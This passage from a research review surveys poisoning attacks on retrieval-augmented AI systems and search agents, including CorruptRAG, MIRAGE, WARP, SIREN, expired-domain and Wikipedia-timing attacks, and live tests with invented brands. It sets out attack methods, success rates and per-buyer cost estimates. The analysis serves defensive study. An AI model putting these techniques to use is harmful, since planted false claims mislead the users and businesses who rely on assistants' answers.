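Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one text per question. The text describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information, exploiting language models' tendency to favor recent claims. They report higher success rates than four earlier attacks on three question sets. The attack saves texts but adds a requirement, because the attacker has to know the correct answer to discredit it. An attacker can get that answer from a public system by asking, but an outsider attacking a closed company store usually can't and would have to learn it some other way.

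CorruptRAG has two versions. The simpler one joins the question and the two answers in a fixed template, and it may fail when a user asks a related question. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as a passage that reads like fact, which can also mislead the system on related questions. One planted text can then replace several, which can lower the attacker's costs.

### When the wording is unknown

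*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the question. The attacker also knows nothing about the retriever or the model, and can insert only one document. A language model takes a genuine document, such as a medical article, and writes 18 practice questions for every fact, three in the style of each of six kinds of searcher, from novice to expert. It then rewrites the document with the fact changed and works some of the questions into the prose. Finally, it revises the document for up to 20 rounds, keeping the versions that a stand-in retriever ranks highly and a stand-in model accepts over the original.

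The experiment covered biomedical literature (the BioASQ question set), company financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe). The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each. In each trial, they inserted one document, asked the system a real question from the set and then removed the document. The attack software had never seen the question. The system retrieved five documents, GPT-4o mini answered, and another language model judged whether the answer was both wrong and consistent with the planted document.

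For BioASQ, Chen and colleagues report a retrieval rate of 75.7% and an attack success rate of 78.34%. The success rate can't refer to all 1,000 trials, because the attack cannot succeed more often than the system retrieves its document. It matches 593 successes in the 757 trials where the document was retrieved. In the terms used for the loss chain, E is 75.7%, A is 78.34%, and their product, the overall success rate, is 59.3%. The overall rate is 95.5% for FinQA and 74.8% for TiEBe. Using 78.34% as the overall success rate for BioASQ would overstate the risk by about a third.

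In these trials the attacker knows which fact the question is about but not its wording. Chen and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which one document has to mislead the system on whichever of the document's facts a user asks about. Multiplied out in the same way, the success rates were 18.8% for BioASQ, 17.3% for FinQA and 15.7% for TiEBe. A fraudster who wants to change a supplier's account number faces the easier case, because they know which fact matters. Someone who wants to discredit a whole medical guideline is closer to the harder one.

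Inserting more documents makes the attack more successful, but with diminishing returns. When the attacker inserted five versions of the document instead of one, the adoption rate on BioASQ rose from 78.34% to 90.20% for a known fact and from 46.77% to 53.90% in the harder case. The overall success rate for a known fact would then be at most 90%, and at least 68% if five documents are retrieved at least as often as one. That is 9 to 31 percentage points higher than with one document.

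### A stricter test on building regulations

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), reports much lower rates. The attacks targeted a system that answers questions about UK building standards. The system used LightRAG, open-source software that searches both text passages and a graph of linked facts that a language model extracts from them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model wrote the answers. The 150 test questions mostly ask for specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and the planted passages give a different value.

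The thesis fixed its hypotheses and most of its scoring rules before the first attack. An answer counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required correct values and was not a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and a target counted as successfully attacked if most of those answers met these criteria.

Planting five passages per question succeeded on 33 of the 150 targets, or 22%. With so few targets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 29%. The system retrieved the planted text every time, even when there was only one passage, so almost all the failures occurred because the model did not adopt the planted value. Success still rose with the number of passages, because more copies made the model more likely to adopt that value.

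Several differences could explain the gap between 22% and PoisonedRAG's 97%. LightRAG gave the model up to 20 text passages, so the five planted ones were a quarter of them, and it also supplied descriptions from the graph. The model is about three years newer than PoisonedRAG's. An answer that mentions both the correct and the false value would count as a success under PoisonedRAG's string matching but not under the thesis's rule. Building regulations also state their values explicitly, so the model has a clear statement to compare with the planted one. Neither experiment varies these factors one at a time, so the gap does not measure how much safer new models are.

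Strict scoring can also miss part of an attack's effect. The thesis describes three further cases in which the planted text was a fabricated notice of an official amendment. The system repeated the notice in all 18 answers. Many of those answers still gave the right value and were counted as correct, but a builder who reads that the rules have just changed may act on the notice.

The thesis also attacked the graph directly, by planting text intended to create false links between facts. It had predicted that this would work better than planting ordinary passages, but the attack succeeded on only 22 of the 150 targets. Graph designs also differ in how easily an attacker can get text into their search results. In the KEPo experiments on another graph-based system, planted texts usually did not appear in the first five results, while LightRAG retrieved the planted passages every time.

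### Competing text and retrieval depth

A large store's size alone offers little protection. When Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on 21 million passages from English Wikipedia, the success rates were between 94% and 100%. A reproduction that He cites found that success fell as a store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. The two results are compatible if success depends on how many passages answer the same question. In a store of ten documents, a planted text may be the only one on its subject. Adding a thousand related documents can introduce several that compete with it, but adding millions of passages on other subjects would not.

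Chen and colleagues tested the effect of competing documents by keeping one planted document in the BioASQ store and increasing the number of differently worded documents with the correct answer from one to five. The adoption rate for a known fact fell from 78.34% to 63.04%, and the planted document reached the model less often. Well-documented facts are therefore only slightly harder to falsify. Subjects on which little has been written, such as new products, obscure suppliers and very recent events, are easier targets.

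Retrieving more passages lets in more planted text but also more honest text. On BioASQ these two effects almost exactly cancel out:

| Documents retrieved | Exposure rate | Adoption rate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

An operator who doubled the number of documents twice would have gained nothing, although Chen and colleagues describe the fall in the adoption rate as a decline in the attack's performance. The operator would also have gained nothing in the harder case, where overall success is 18.8%, 16.8% and 19.1% at the three document counts.

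Retrieving more passages has a different effect when the planted texts already rank at the top, as they did in PoisonedRAG, because the extra passages can then only dilute them. With 50 passages retrieved, five of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Retrieving more is therefore worth considering against an attacker who knows the question and can write texts that rank first. However, it makes every answer more expensive, because the model has to read ten times as much, and an attacker who can plant more texts can regain some of the lost success.

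The type of retriever matters less. PoisonedRAG succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions with three different retrievers, and 83% to 91% of the time on MS-MARCO. Chen and colleagues found that either combining embeddings with keyword search or having a second model reorder the results reduced overall attack success for a known fact from 59.3% to about 57%. MIRAGE's documents also worked against retrievers other than the one used to prepare them, so keeping the choice of retriever secret offers little protection.

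A system that decides when to search seems harder to poison. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching the store until it is ready to answer. Their attack succeeded on 72% of its targets from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. They did not investigate the reason, which may be that the agent's queries differ from the question the attacker copied into the texts. All these tests also had only one attacker, whereas on the open web rivals promoting different answers would compete for the same few places among the retrieved texts.

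### Simple attacks and elaborate ones

The evidence is mixed on whether technical skill and knowledge of the system help an attacker much. Zou and colleagues tested a version of their attack that uses the retriever's parameters to adjust the opening words of each text. This adjustment took about 26 seconds of computing per text, whereas copying the question takes practically no time. With PaLM 2, the adjusted texts succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of targets in the three question sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for texts that copied the question. With 100 targets per set, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

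Even without a copy of the question, the false passage succeeded on every HotpotQA target. On Natural Questions, fewer than half of these passages were retrieved, and the success rate fell to 69%.

MIRAGE is considerably more elaborate, and its advantage depends on the task. Chen and colleagues compared it with PoisonedRAG and with a planted instruction that tells the model what to answer, giving each attack the same practice questions in place of the real one. Their reported rates give the following shares of all trials in which the attack succeeded:

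| Target | MIRAGE | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, BioASQ | 59% | 39% | 23% |
| Known fact, FinQA | 96% | 83% | 80% |
| Known fact, TiEBe | 75% | 54% | 27% |
| Any fact in the document, BioASQ | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| Any fact in the document, FinQA | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Any fact in the document, TiEBe | 16% | 12% | 10% |

The additional work raises success by about 20 points for a known fact in biomedical literature or news, but hardly at all for an unknown fact in a financial report. MIRAGE's texts also read more naturally than a passage that opens with a copied question, which may help them get past a human moderator.

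More sophisticated attacks can even be less effective. Chen and colleagues also adapted GCG, a method that searches for strings of characters that push a model towards a chosen answer. The system almost never retrieved the resulting texts, and the attack never succeeded. A lack of technical expertise will therefore not keep many attackers away, because anyone who can guess the question and write a plausible paragraph can mount a fairly effective attack.

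### What the texts cost to write

PoisonedRAG's passages are only about 30 words long, so the figure from KEPo of roughly 700 tokens per text is a cautious basis for an estimate. Token prices differ greatly between models. Suppose the attacker pays $10 per million tokens and needs 2.69 attempts per text, the highest average in PoisonedRAG. Five texts then take

5 × 2.69 × 700 = 9,415 tokens

and cost about 9 cents. The published averages appear to leave out the call that tests each passage, since every attempt needs one and the averages for two of the question sets are below two calls in total. If testing used as many tokens as writing, the cost would be 19 cents. At ten times the assumed price it would still be under $2. A single text, as in CorruptRAG, costs about 2 cents on the same assumptions, or 4 cents with testing.

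MIRAGE costs more because it revises the document many times. Twenty rounds with six new versions each make 120 versions, and each version takes about five model calls to write, test and judge. Planning the revisions takes two more calls per round, which brings the total to about 640 calls. If each call handles 3,000 tokens, which is a guess, the document costs about $19. Chen and colleagues list the computing cost as a limitation of their method, but $19 would deter very few attackers who stand to make money.

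An attacker can also avoid these charges by running a free model. Passages written by LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, succeeded on 92% of the Natural Questions targets. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model that revises MIRAGE's documents with one a thirtieth the size, the adoption rate fell only from 78% to 69%.

The cost of getting texts into the source is likely to be much higher. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to post each text under a plausible account and earns $20 an hour. Five texts then cost about $17 to post, around 180 times the 9 cents for writing them. If a closed store requires a bribe of $5,000 instead, the writing disappears from the calculation altogether. The entry condition shows what each attack must bring in to be worthwhile:

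| Cost of access | Gain needed at 97% success | Gain needed at 22% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.10 | $0.43 |
| $17 for posting | $18 | $78 |
| $5,000 bribe | $5,150 | $22,700 |

Poisoning succeeded less often against the building-regulation system than in PoisonedRAG, which raises the required gain by a factor of 4.4. Having to pay a bribe for access, rather than getting it free, raises the required gain by a factor of about 50,000. None of these experiments measured the cost of access, the largest item in the attacker's budget.

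Access costs also affect how many documents an attacker should plant. The five documents in MIRAGE's larger attack were paraphrases of one another, so the four additional ones cost almost nothing to write. Posting them at $3.33 each costs about $13 and raises success by 9 to 31 percentage points. They are worth adding if a successful attack would bring in more than $43 to $148, depending on how much they raise success. A single document is the better choice for an attacker with little to gain, while one who hopes to redirect a $50,000 payment would do best to plant as many as possible without being noticed.

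## Measurements of how cheaply web sources can be changed

In laboratory experiments, researchers measure the cost of writing a false text but assume that the attacker can place it in the source. Studies of the web fill part of this gap by reporting prices for taking over websites and counting how often AI systems retrieve pages that anyone can edit. Most of the prices are low. It is harder to measure the chance that the altered text reaches an AI system and stays in place long enough to matter.

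### Expired domains

The first such price came from research on training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten image collections that developers use to train AI models, the largest of which lists more than two billion images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers release only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and supply different images to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

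Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain on the lists, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which are slow and expensive to buy. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar to work out how many images a given budget would control. At the prices Google charged in July 2023, less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each collection. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each per year.

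The paper's text says $1,000 would buy 0.02% to 0.79% of a collection, while its results table, which adds three collections released later, lists minimum shares from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older collections contain more expired domains, but even a new one can be vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of its images, because its publishers had spent nearly a year gathering the addresses and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

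Such small shares can affect a model. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. They also bought six domains from each collection and recorded who requested the images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

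Researchers searched two collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found no sign of an attack. One collection contained a single case, a speculator who showed advertisements, and a sample of a few thousand domains from the other contained none. The attack cost $60 and had been possible for years, so its apparent absence supports the economists' point that a cheap attack is not necessarily profitable.

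All this concerns training data, and only part of it applies to retrieval. Domains cost the same, and people and software still trust an address after its owner changes. A company that restricts its assistant to a list of approved websites is therefore vulnerable if one of their domains lapses. The percentages don't apply, because anyone who trains on a collection downloads everything it lists, so the buyer's images are certain to be included. A page on the open web has to outrank its competitors to be retrieved, and a search engine may demote a site that has changed hands.

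### Edits to Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues also estimated how easily an attacker could get false text into the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Wikipedia produces these copies twice a month, using software that goes through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and edit the article just before. The false text stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverts the edit minutes later.

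The researchers took 18 months of edit records and measured the time between each reversion and the edit before it, without making any malicious edits themselves. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Allowing for errors in the timing, they estimate that at least 6.5% of false edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the copy. For other languages, the figure ranges from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A large campaign would get a smaller share of its edits into the copy, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders.

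A company that loads a copy of Wikipedia into its own knowledge base faces the same risk as the developers, and its assistant would repeat the false passage until the next update. By Carlini and colleagues' figures, waiting one day instead of five minutes before loading an edit would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%. An AI search engine that reads the live article is less vulnerable to the timing trick, because it eventually picks up the reversion.

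### Pages that agents retrieve repeatedly

An attacker who plans to edit a page that already ranks well needs to know which page AI systems will retrieve. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how predictable this is for deep-research agents. They call their attack WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning).

The researchers generated 4,334 questions on 199 topics and drew a random sample of 11 groups containing 176 questions, on subjects such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin. They chose topics on which community advice is useful and manipulation could be lucrative, so the results do not represent web searches in general. They gave the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which searched Google through a paid interface and wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini, now an old model.

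User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of it came from Reddit. For an attacker, the more useful figure is how many different questions lead to the same page. Zhang and colleagues define the recurrence of a page u over a group of questions Q as

recurrence(u) = (questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (all questions in Q)

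A page is recurring if the agent retrieves it for at least two questions in the group. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 groups had a recurring page that the public could write to. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 differently worded questions comparing products. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so one edit could affect both agents. Weight-loss supplements were the exception, with at most one recurring page per agent, probably because health authorities' sites dominate the results.

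Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that each run to find these pages costs an attacker two cents. At that price, running all 176 questions would cost about $3.50.

### The effect of 13 added words

To avoid posting false recommendations on the live web, Zhang and colleagues built software that sits between the agent and the search service. Whenever a real search returned the target page, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product to that result's summary, which is normally about 25 words long. If the search did not return the page, the software added nothing.

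With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cite the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that mention the product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mentions among exposed reports only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The last row, the adoption rate, is the source of a widely quoted range of 38% to 51%. The paper's abstract describes that range as the share of all reports that cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The introduction, like Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*, describes it as the share that mention the product among reports whose search returned the altered text. The results table matches the introduction. The attack succeeded in 22% to 37% of all reports. Altering three pages per topic instead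 of one raised this to between 33% and 46%.

Even these rates may be too high for agents that read only summaries. In the emulation, the added words always appear in the summary, whereas a real search engine shows only part of a long page, which may not include a new comment. A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end, where they are least likely to be read. With three altered threads per topic, the product was mentioned in 18% to 31% of all reports and 30% to 53% of exposed reports.

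Results also varied by subject. Exposed reports mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as dubious.

After moderators of forums on medical supplements reported attempts at this kind of manipulation, the researchers adapted 460 questions from these forums and put them to Co-STORM. The altered text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned a compound that does not exist. The agent therefore adopted the altered text in 46.5% of the cases where it was exposed to it, close to its 50.6% in the main test. Nearly all of the fall from 31% to 10% is due to lower exposure, because the supplement questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same page. For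 a budget, 10% is probably the better starting point when users ask about many different things, and 31% when they all ask much the same question.

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences:

- Blocking eight user-generated platforms stops the attack on those sites but leaves the agent with fewer sources. Co-STORM read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.
- A filter for unnatural-sounding text failed because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. It would have removed the wrong ones.
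- Comparing finished reports failed too. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other.

The paper concludes that no defence works without lowering the quality of the reports. But blocking lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues say that their scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That may be true, but there is still little evidence that blocking does serious harm, at least for this agent.

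### Commercial deep-research products

Zhang and colleagues also put the same 176 questions to two commercial products, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. Outsiders can't see which pages these products retrieve, so the researchers counted the pages they cite. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 such pages for more than one question on the same topic, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract 19 times.

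These counts suggest that Gemini is more exposed, but a product may read many pages that it does not cite. The researchers did not attack either product. Both search from their companies' own servers, where the emulation software can't intervene, so an attack would have required publishing false recommendations where real users could find them. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded included a complete poisoning test on a commercial product. The success rates therefore come from open-source agents, and it is uncertain how well they apply to the products most people use.

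### False claims with supporting evidence

Thirteen words in a forum are weak evidence, so a careful agent might look for confirmation, but an attacker can plant that too. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested how ten recent models respond as false evidence becomes more elaborate.

The researchers built a private search engine over 72,039 real web pages and added 770 poisoned ones, an average of five for each of 154 brands. The agents answered 120 shopping questions. For up to ten rounds, they could run a search, which returned only titles and addresses, or open a page. The researchers kept the invented brand, the false claim and the number of poisoned pages the same, and varied only the presentation, which had three levels. At the first level, a page such as a community post only made the claim. At the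 second, the claim appeared within a buying guide or a review. At the third, the pages added ratings, certifications, test reports and customer feedback that seemed to confirm it.

An agent counted as fooled if its final answer presented the invented brand favourably, even as merely "worth considering". The table gives the share of exposed questions on which this happened:

| | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent proof |
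|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60% | 59% | 69% |
| Average of all ten models | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| Average with a warning in the prompt | 29% | 36% | 39% |

Newer models are still vulnerable once the attacker's text reaches them. Adding apparent proof to a claim raised the attacker's success rate by only eight percentage points on average, and it made no difference against Kimi K3. An attacker who has to pay for every page might reasonably settle for bare claims, although adding apparent proof raised the success rate by 22 points against Claude Opus 4.8.

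Agents warned to be careful about manipulated sources used about 25% more tokens and gave slightly less useful answers. The share of exposed runs in which an agent looked for and found independent evidence rose from about 2% to 17%. This share was the same at all three levels, so less frequent checking doesn't explain why agents still endorsed the invented brand more often at the third level. Bi and colleagues suggest that agents at that level were less likely to change their minds after checking, but they have only 23 relevant runs, three of them at the third level.

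These rates measure adoption only among exposed questions. The percentages are consistent with about 64 exposed questions out of 120, which would make the success rate over all questions roughly half the figures in the table. That lower rate applies only to the researchers' own search engine, where 1% of all pages were poisoned. On the open web, the attacker's pages would have to compete with many more pages about real brands.

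### Moving a business to first place

A business may gain little from a mention if its rivals appear above it. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who controls a single page can move a chosen business to the top of an AI system's list. They gave four requests, such as one for the top five restaurants in a large city, to two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and saved the pages each model found. They then edited one saved page and gave the model the same set of pages in the same order, so that they could trace a change in the ranking to the edit.

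The chosen business was missing from the original list in seven of the eight combinations of request and model, and came third in the other. A language model edited the page, read the resulting list and tried again, up to 20 times. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, ranging from visible claims to text hidden in image descriptions. The researchers tried all 23 on two of the requests and the eight most successful on the other two.

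The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials with edited pages and in none of 160 runs with unedited pages. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, so the 50% success rate applies to an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker can test edits on saved copies and put only the final version on the live page. When Caville and colleagues gave the 62 successful pages to the models again in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time. A trial therefore had about a 40% chance of producing a successful edit that worked again in a later session.

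With all 23 techniques, the attack succeeded less often against Sonnet (26% of trials) than against Haiku (61%), although the two models had found different pages. Visible text that stated a false ranking as fact succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions to the model succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet's answers sometimes included a warning about the instructions. In one trial, its answers attributed an invented rating to the business when the business ranked second, but repeated the rating as fact once the business ranked first.

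SIREN needs far more computing than WARP. The trials used 443.6 million tokens, or about 3.6 million each, mostly because the model had to reread all the pages after every edit. At the $10 per million tokens assumed for the laboratory attacks, a trial would cost $36 and each first place $72, which a hotel could recover with a single booking. The true cost is probably lower because almost half of the tokens were cached, and providers usually charge less for those.

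The study's weak point is that it starts after retrieval, so it does not test whether a live search would still return the edited page. Caville and colleagues also covered only eight combinations with models from one company. The threat model in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) goes further by assuming that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for every targeted query.

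Full research runs may also be harder to manipulate than a single list. In 3,520 simulated runs, Luo and colleagues found that promotional pages and injected instructions almost never made the attacker's product the top pick. But planted pages that introduced a made-up measure of quality favouring the product made it the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports.

### Prices of accounts, comments and votes

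An attacker needs accounts to edit a forum or wiki at any scale. Most platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent to a phone, and sellers offer these codes online. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a University of Cambridge index that tracks the codes' daily price for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Prices start at 8 cents, according to *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025). The website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives a typical price of about 50 cents and cites a NATO research centre's finding that €10 buys 200 fake comments on social media, or €0.05 each.

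New accounts attract suspicion, and many forums restrict them, so sellers advertise accounts as aged or as having real followers. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found this on six underground markets, the largest of which offered only 37 accounts. Trade on the open web is much larger. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one site, Fameswap, at a total asking price of $366.7 million.

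That is an average asking price of about $14,400 per account, but few buyers seem to pay that much. In the 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount, buyers paid $1.16 million in total, or about $730 per transaction. Sixteen listings were priced above $1 million, which inflates the average asking price. Even $730 is probably more than an attacker on a forum would need to spend, because these prices mostly reflect the account's audience, and an AI system may retrieve a comment whether or not its author has any followers.

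Upvotes can move a comment towards the top of a thread, where an agent is more likely to read it. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) recorded purchases of 77,104 Reddit upvotes through one website for small online jobs, and noted that a few hundred could have a large effect in a specialised forum. The figure is old, and platforms may have become better at detecting such votes. Paid articles on established websites are another way to get text onto a page that ranks well, but their prices are less well documented.

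### How long planted text survives

Cheap accounts are of little use if moderators delete the text before a search engine has copied it. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia. Judging by Carlini and colleagues' records, about 10% of the bad edits that volunteers revert there are still in place after a day. The records leave out false edits that nobody has noticed, which are the kind a careful attacker would make. Zhang and colleagues describe a single editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who invented hundreds of articles on Russian history that went undetected for more than a decade. Typical vandalism is easy to spot, so a plausible product recommendation would probably last longer than the average bad edit.

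For Reddit and other forums, which supply most of the editable pages that agents retrieve, Zhang and colleagues did not measure survival.

Survival can be included in the attacker's costs with a simple formula. If each post costs c and has a probability p of lasting until the search engine copies it, the attacker needs 1/p posts on average, so the cost of getting one into the search results is

c/p

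Suppose that an account costs 50 cents. Adding the $3.33 of labour per post assumed for the laboratory attacks makes c $3.83, which is also the cost per surviving post if every post survives. If only one in ten survives, the share of reverted Wikipedia edits that last a day, the cost per surviving post is about $38.

Suppose people ask a deep-research agent 1,000 questions on the topic while the post is in the search results. At the 10% success rate from the supplement test, 100 reports would mention the product, at a cost of 38 cents each. At the 22% to 37% success rates from the main WARP test, each would cost 10 to 18 cents. If one reader in 100 buys the product, the attacker pays $10 to $38 per buyer, which many sellers of supplements or financial products could afford. Faster moderation raises this cost proportionally. If only one post in 100 survived, the attacker would pay about $100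 to $380 per buyer.

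## Live tests and reported manipulation of deployed systems

Zhang and colleagues measured the success of their WARP attack without publishing anything, so their test did not require commercial products to find the false text. A few journalists and marketers have tested commercial products directly by publishing pages about an invented person or brand and then questioning the assistants. News organisations and security companies have also caught sellers and fraudsters using the same method for money. These cases show that a single cheap page can change the answers of widely used products. They are poor evidence of how often attempts succeed, because people seldom publicise the ones that fail.

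### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), it took him 20 minutes to write. He made up the championship and some of his rivals; the others were colleagues who had agreed to appear. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain already had the website, so the article cost only his time, about $7 at the $20 an hour assumed for posting forum comments.

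The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the test under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but the assistants almost certainly found the page by searching the web, because developers take far longer than a day to gather new training data and train a model on it.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Germain's topic was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches Google for it. Researchers call a subject with few credible pages a "data void". In the laboratory, fewer competing documents raised both the exposure rate and the adoption rate. Germain's page had practically no competition, because people don't write articles to refute a claim they have never heard.

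*Poisoning the Well*, a study by the software company Salesforce, also suggests that competing text makes attacks much less successful. Search agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of questions in controlled tests, but to just under a quarter when the collection contained more than 100,000 clean documents.

Publicity can fill a data void. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from xAI's Grok that described Germain's article as deliberately fake and explained the experiment. By then, news reports about the test were competing with the original page. A fraudster who keeps quiet would not prompt this kind of correction.

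A data void is of limited use to an attacker because few people ask the question. In the loss formula, E × A is high, but N, the number of questions a year, is close to zero. The profitable targets are questions that few good pages answer and that people ask when they are about to spend money.

### An invented deodorant and other live tests

Deana Burke, a marketer, tried a question of this kind. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* describes how she bought the domain Morrowen.com for $11.25 on 2 July 2026 and built a three-page website in about an hour, advertising a nonexistent deodorant for people whose skin reacts to baking soda and magnesium. She also published one post on the newsletter platform Substack. She wrote no fake reviews and paid for no coverage, and then left the project alone for 30 days.

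Three weeks after the launch, she asked ChatGPT about skin irritation from those ingredients. With web search on, it put Morrowen first in all four answers, once ahead of a real brand with clinical studies. Morrowen did not appear in answers to 13 more general queries, such as requests for the best deodorant, or when web search was off. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says "other LLMs" recommended it too, but the more detailed account contradicts this.

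The general queries probably failed because established brands dominate the answers. Burke had first asked the three assistants for product recommendations about 8,700 times. One brand, Native, appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorants, according to the marketing vendor Dataiads.

These are small samples. If the answers were independent, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, and no successes out of 13 would be compatible with a rate as high as 25%. But even a 40% success rate on the narrow questions would be enough for many sellers. Burke spent about $31, including an hour's work valued at $20. A seller who made $5 on each deodorant would recover that from seven buyers.

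Two other tests had similar results. Lily Ray, a search engine optimisation specialist, made up a Google algorithm update and described it in a handful of AI-generated posts. *I watched an SEO fake a Google update* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that AI Overviews and Perplexity were presenting it as fact within 24 hours. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a maker of luxury paperweights, built its website in about an hour and spread three conflicting stories about it elsewhere. Almost every assistant he tested used some of the false information. He concluded that assistants favour the most detailed story, even over the company's own site.

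Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* disputes this interpretation, arguing that the paperweight test shows which kinds of content rank well on AI platforms and has nothing to do with AI being fooled. The objection has some force because the company was fictional, so its official site was no truer than the planted stories and assistants had no independent record to check. A real company with customers, press coverage and public filings would be harder to misrepresent. But new businesses don't have much of a record either, so the test is a reasonable guide to their risk of being misrepresented.

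### Endorsements from fake publications

*GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes a larger test run in June 2026 by Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The researchers built a plausible website of gluten-free recipes containing one false medical claim, that colloidal silver can heal coeliac disease. They promoted the claim with common GEO techniques, including invented statistics, fake expert endorsements and articles on other sites that repeated it. In 5,525 runs with five models, they recorded separately whether the model cited the page and whether it promoted the claim.

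The fake articles worked best. Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, promoted the claim in 92% of runs when several such articles surrounded the original page. When the material was also presented as a list, the rate rose to 98%, and GPT-4o mini promoted the claim in 84% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 was partly resistant, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted.

The weaker models apparently treated repetition as independent confirmation, although the attacker controlled all the articles. At the price Burke paid, an attacker could fake such confirmation with five separate domains for about $56, plus a few cents to write an article for each.

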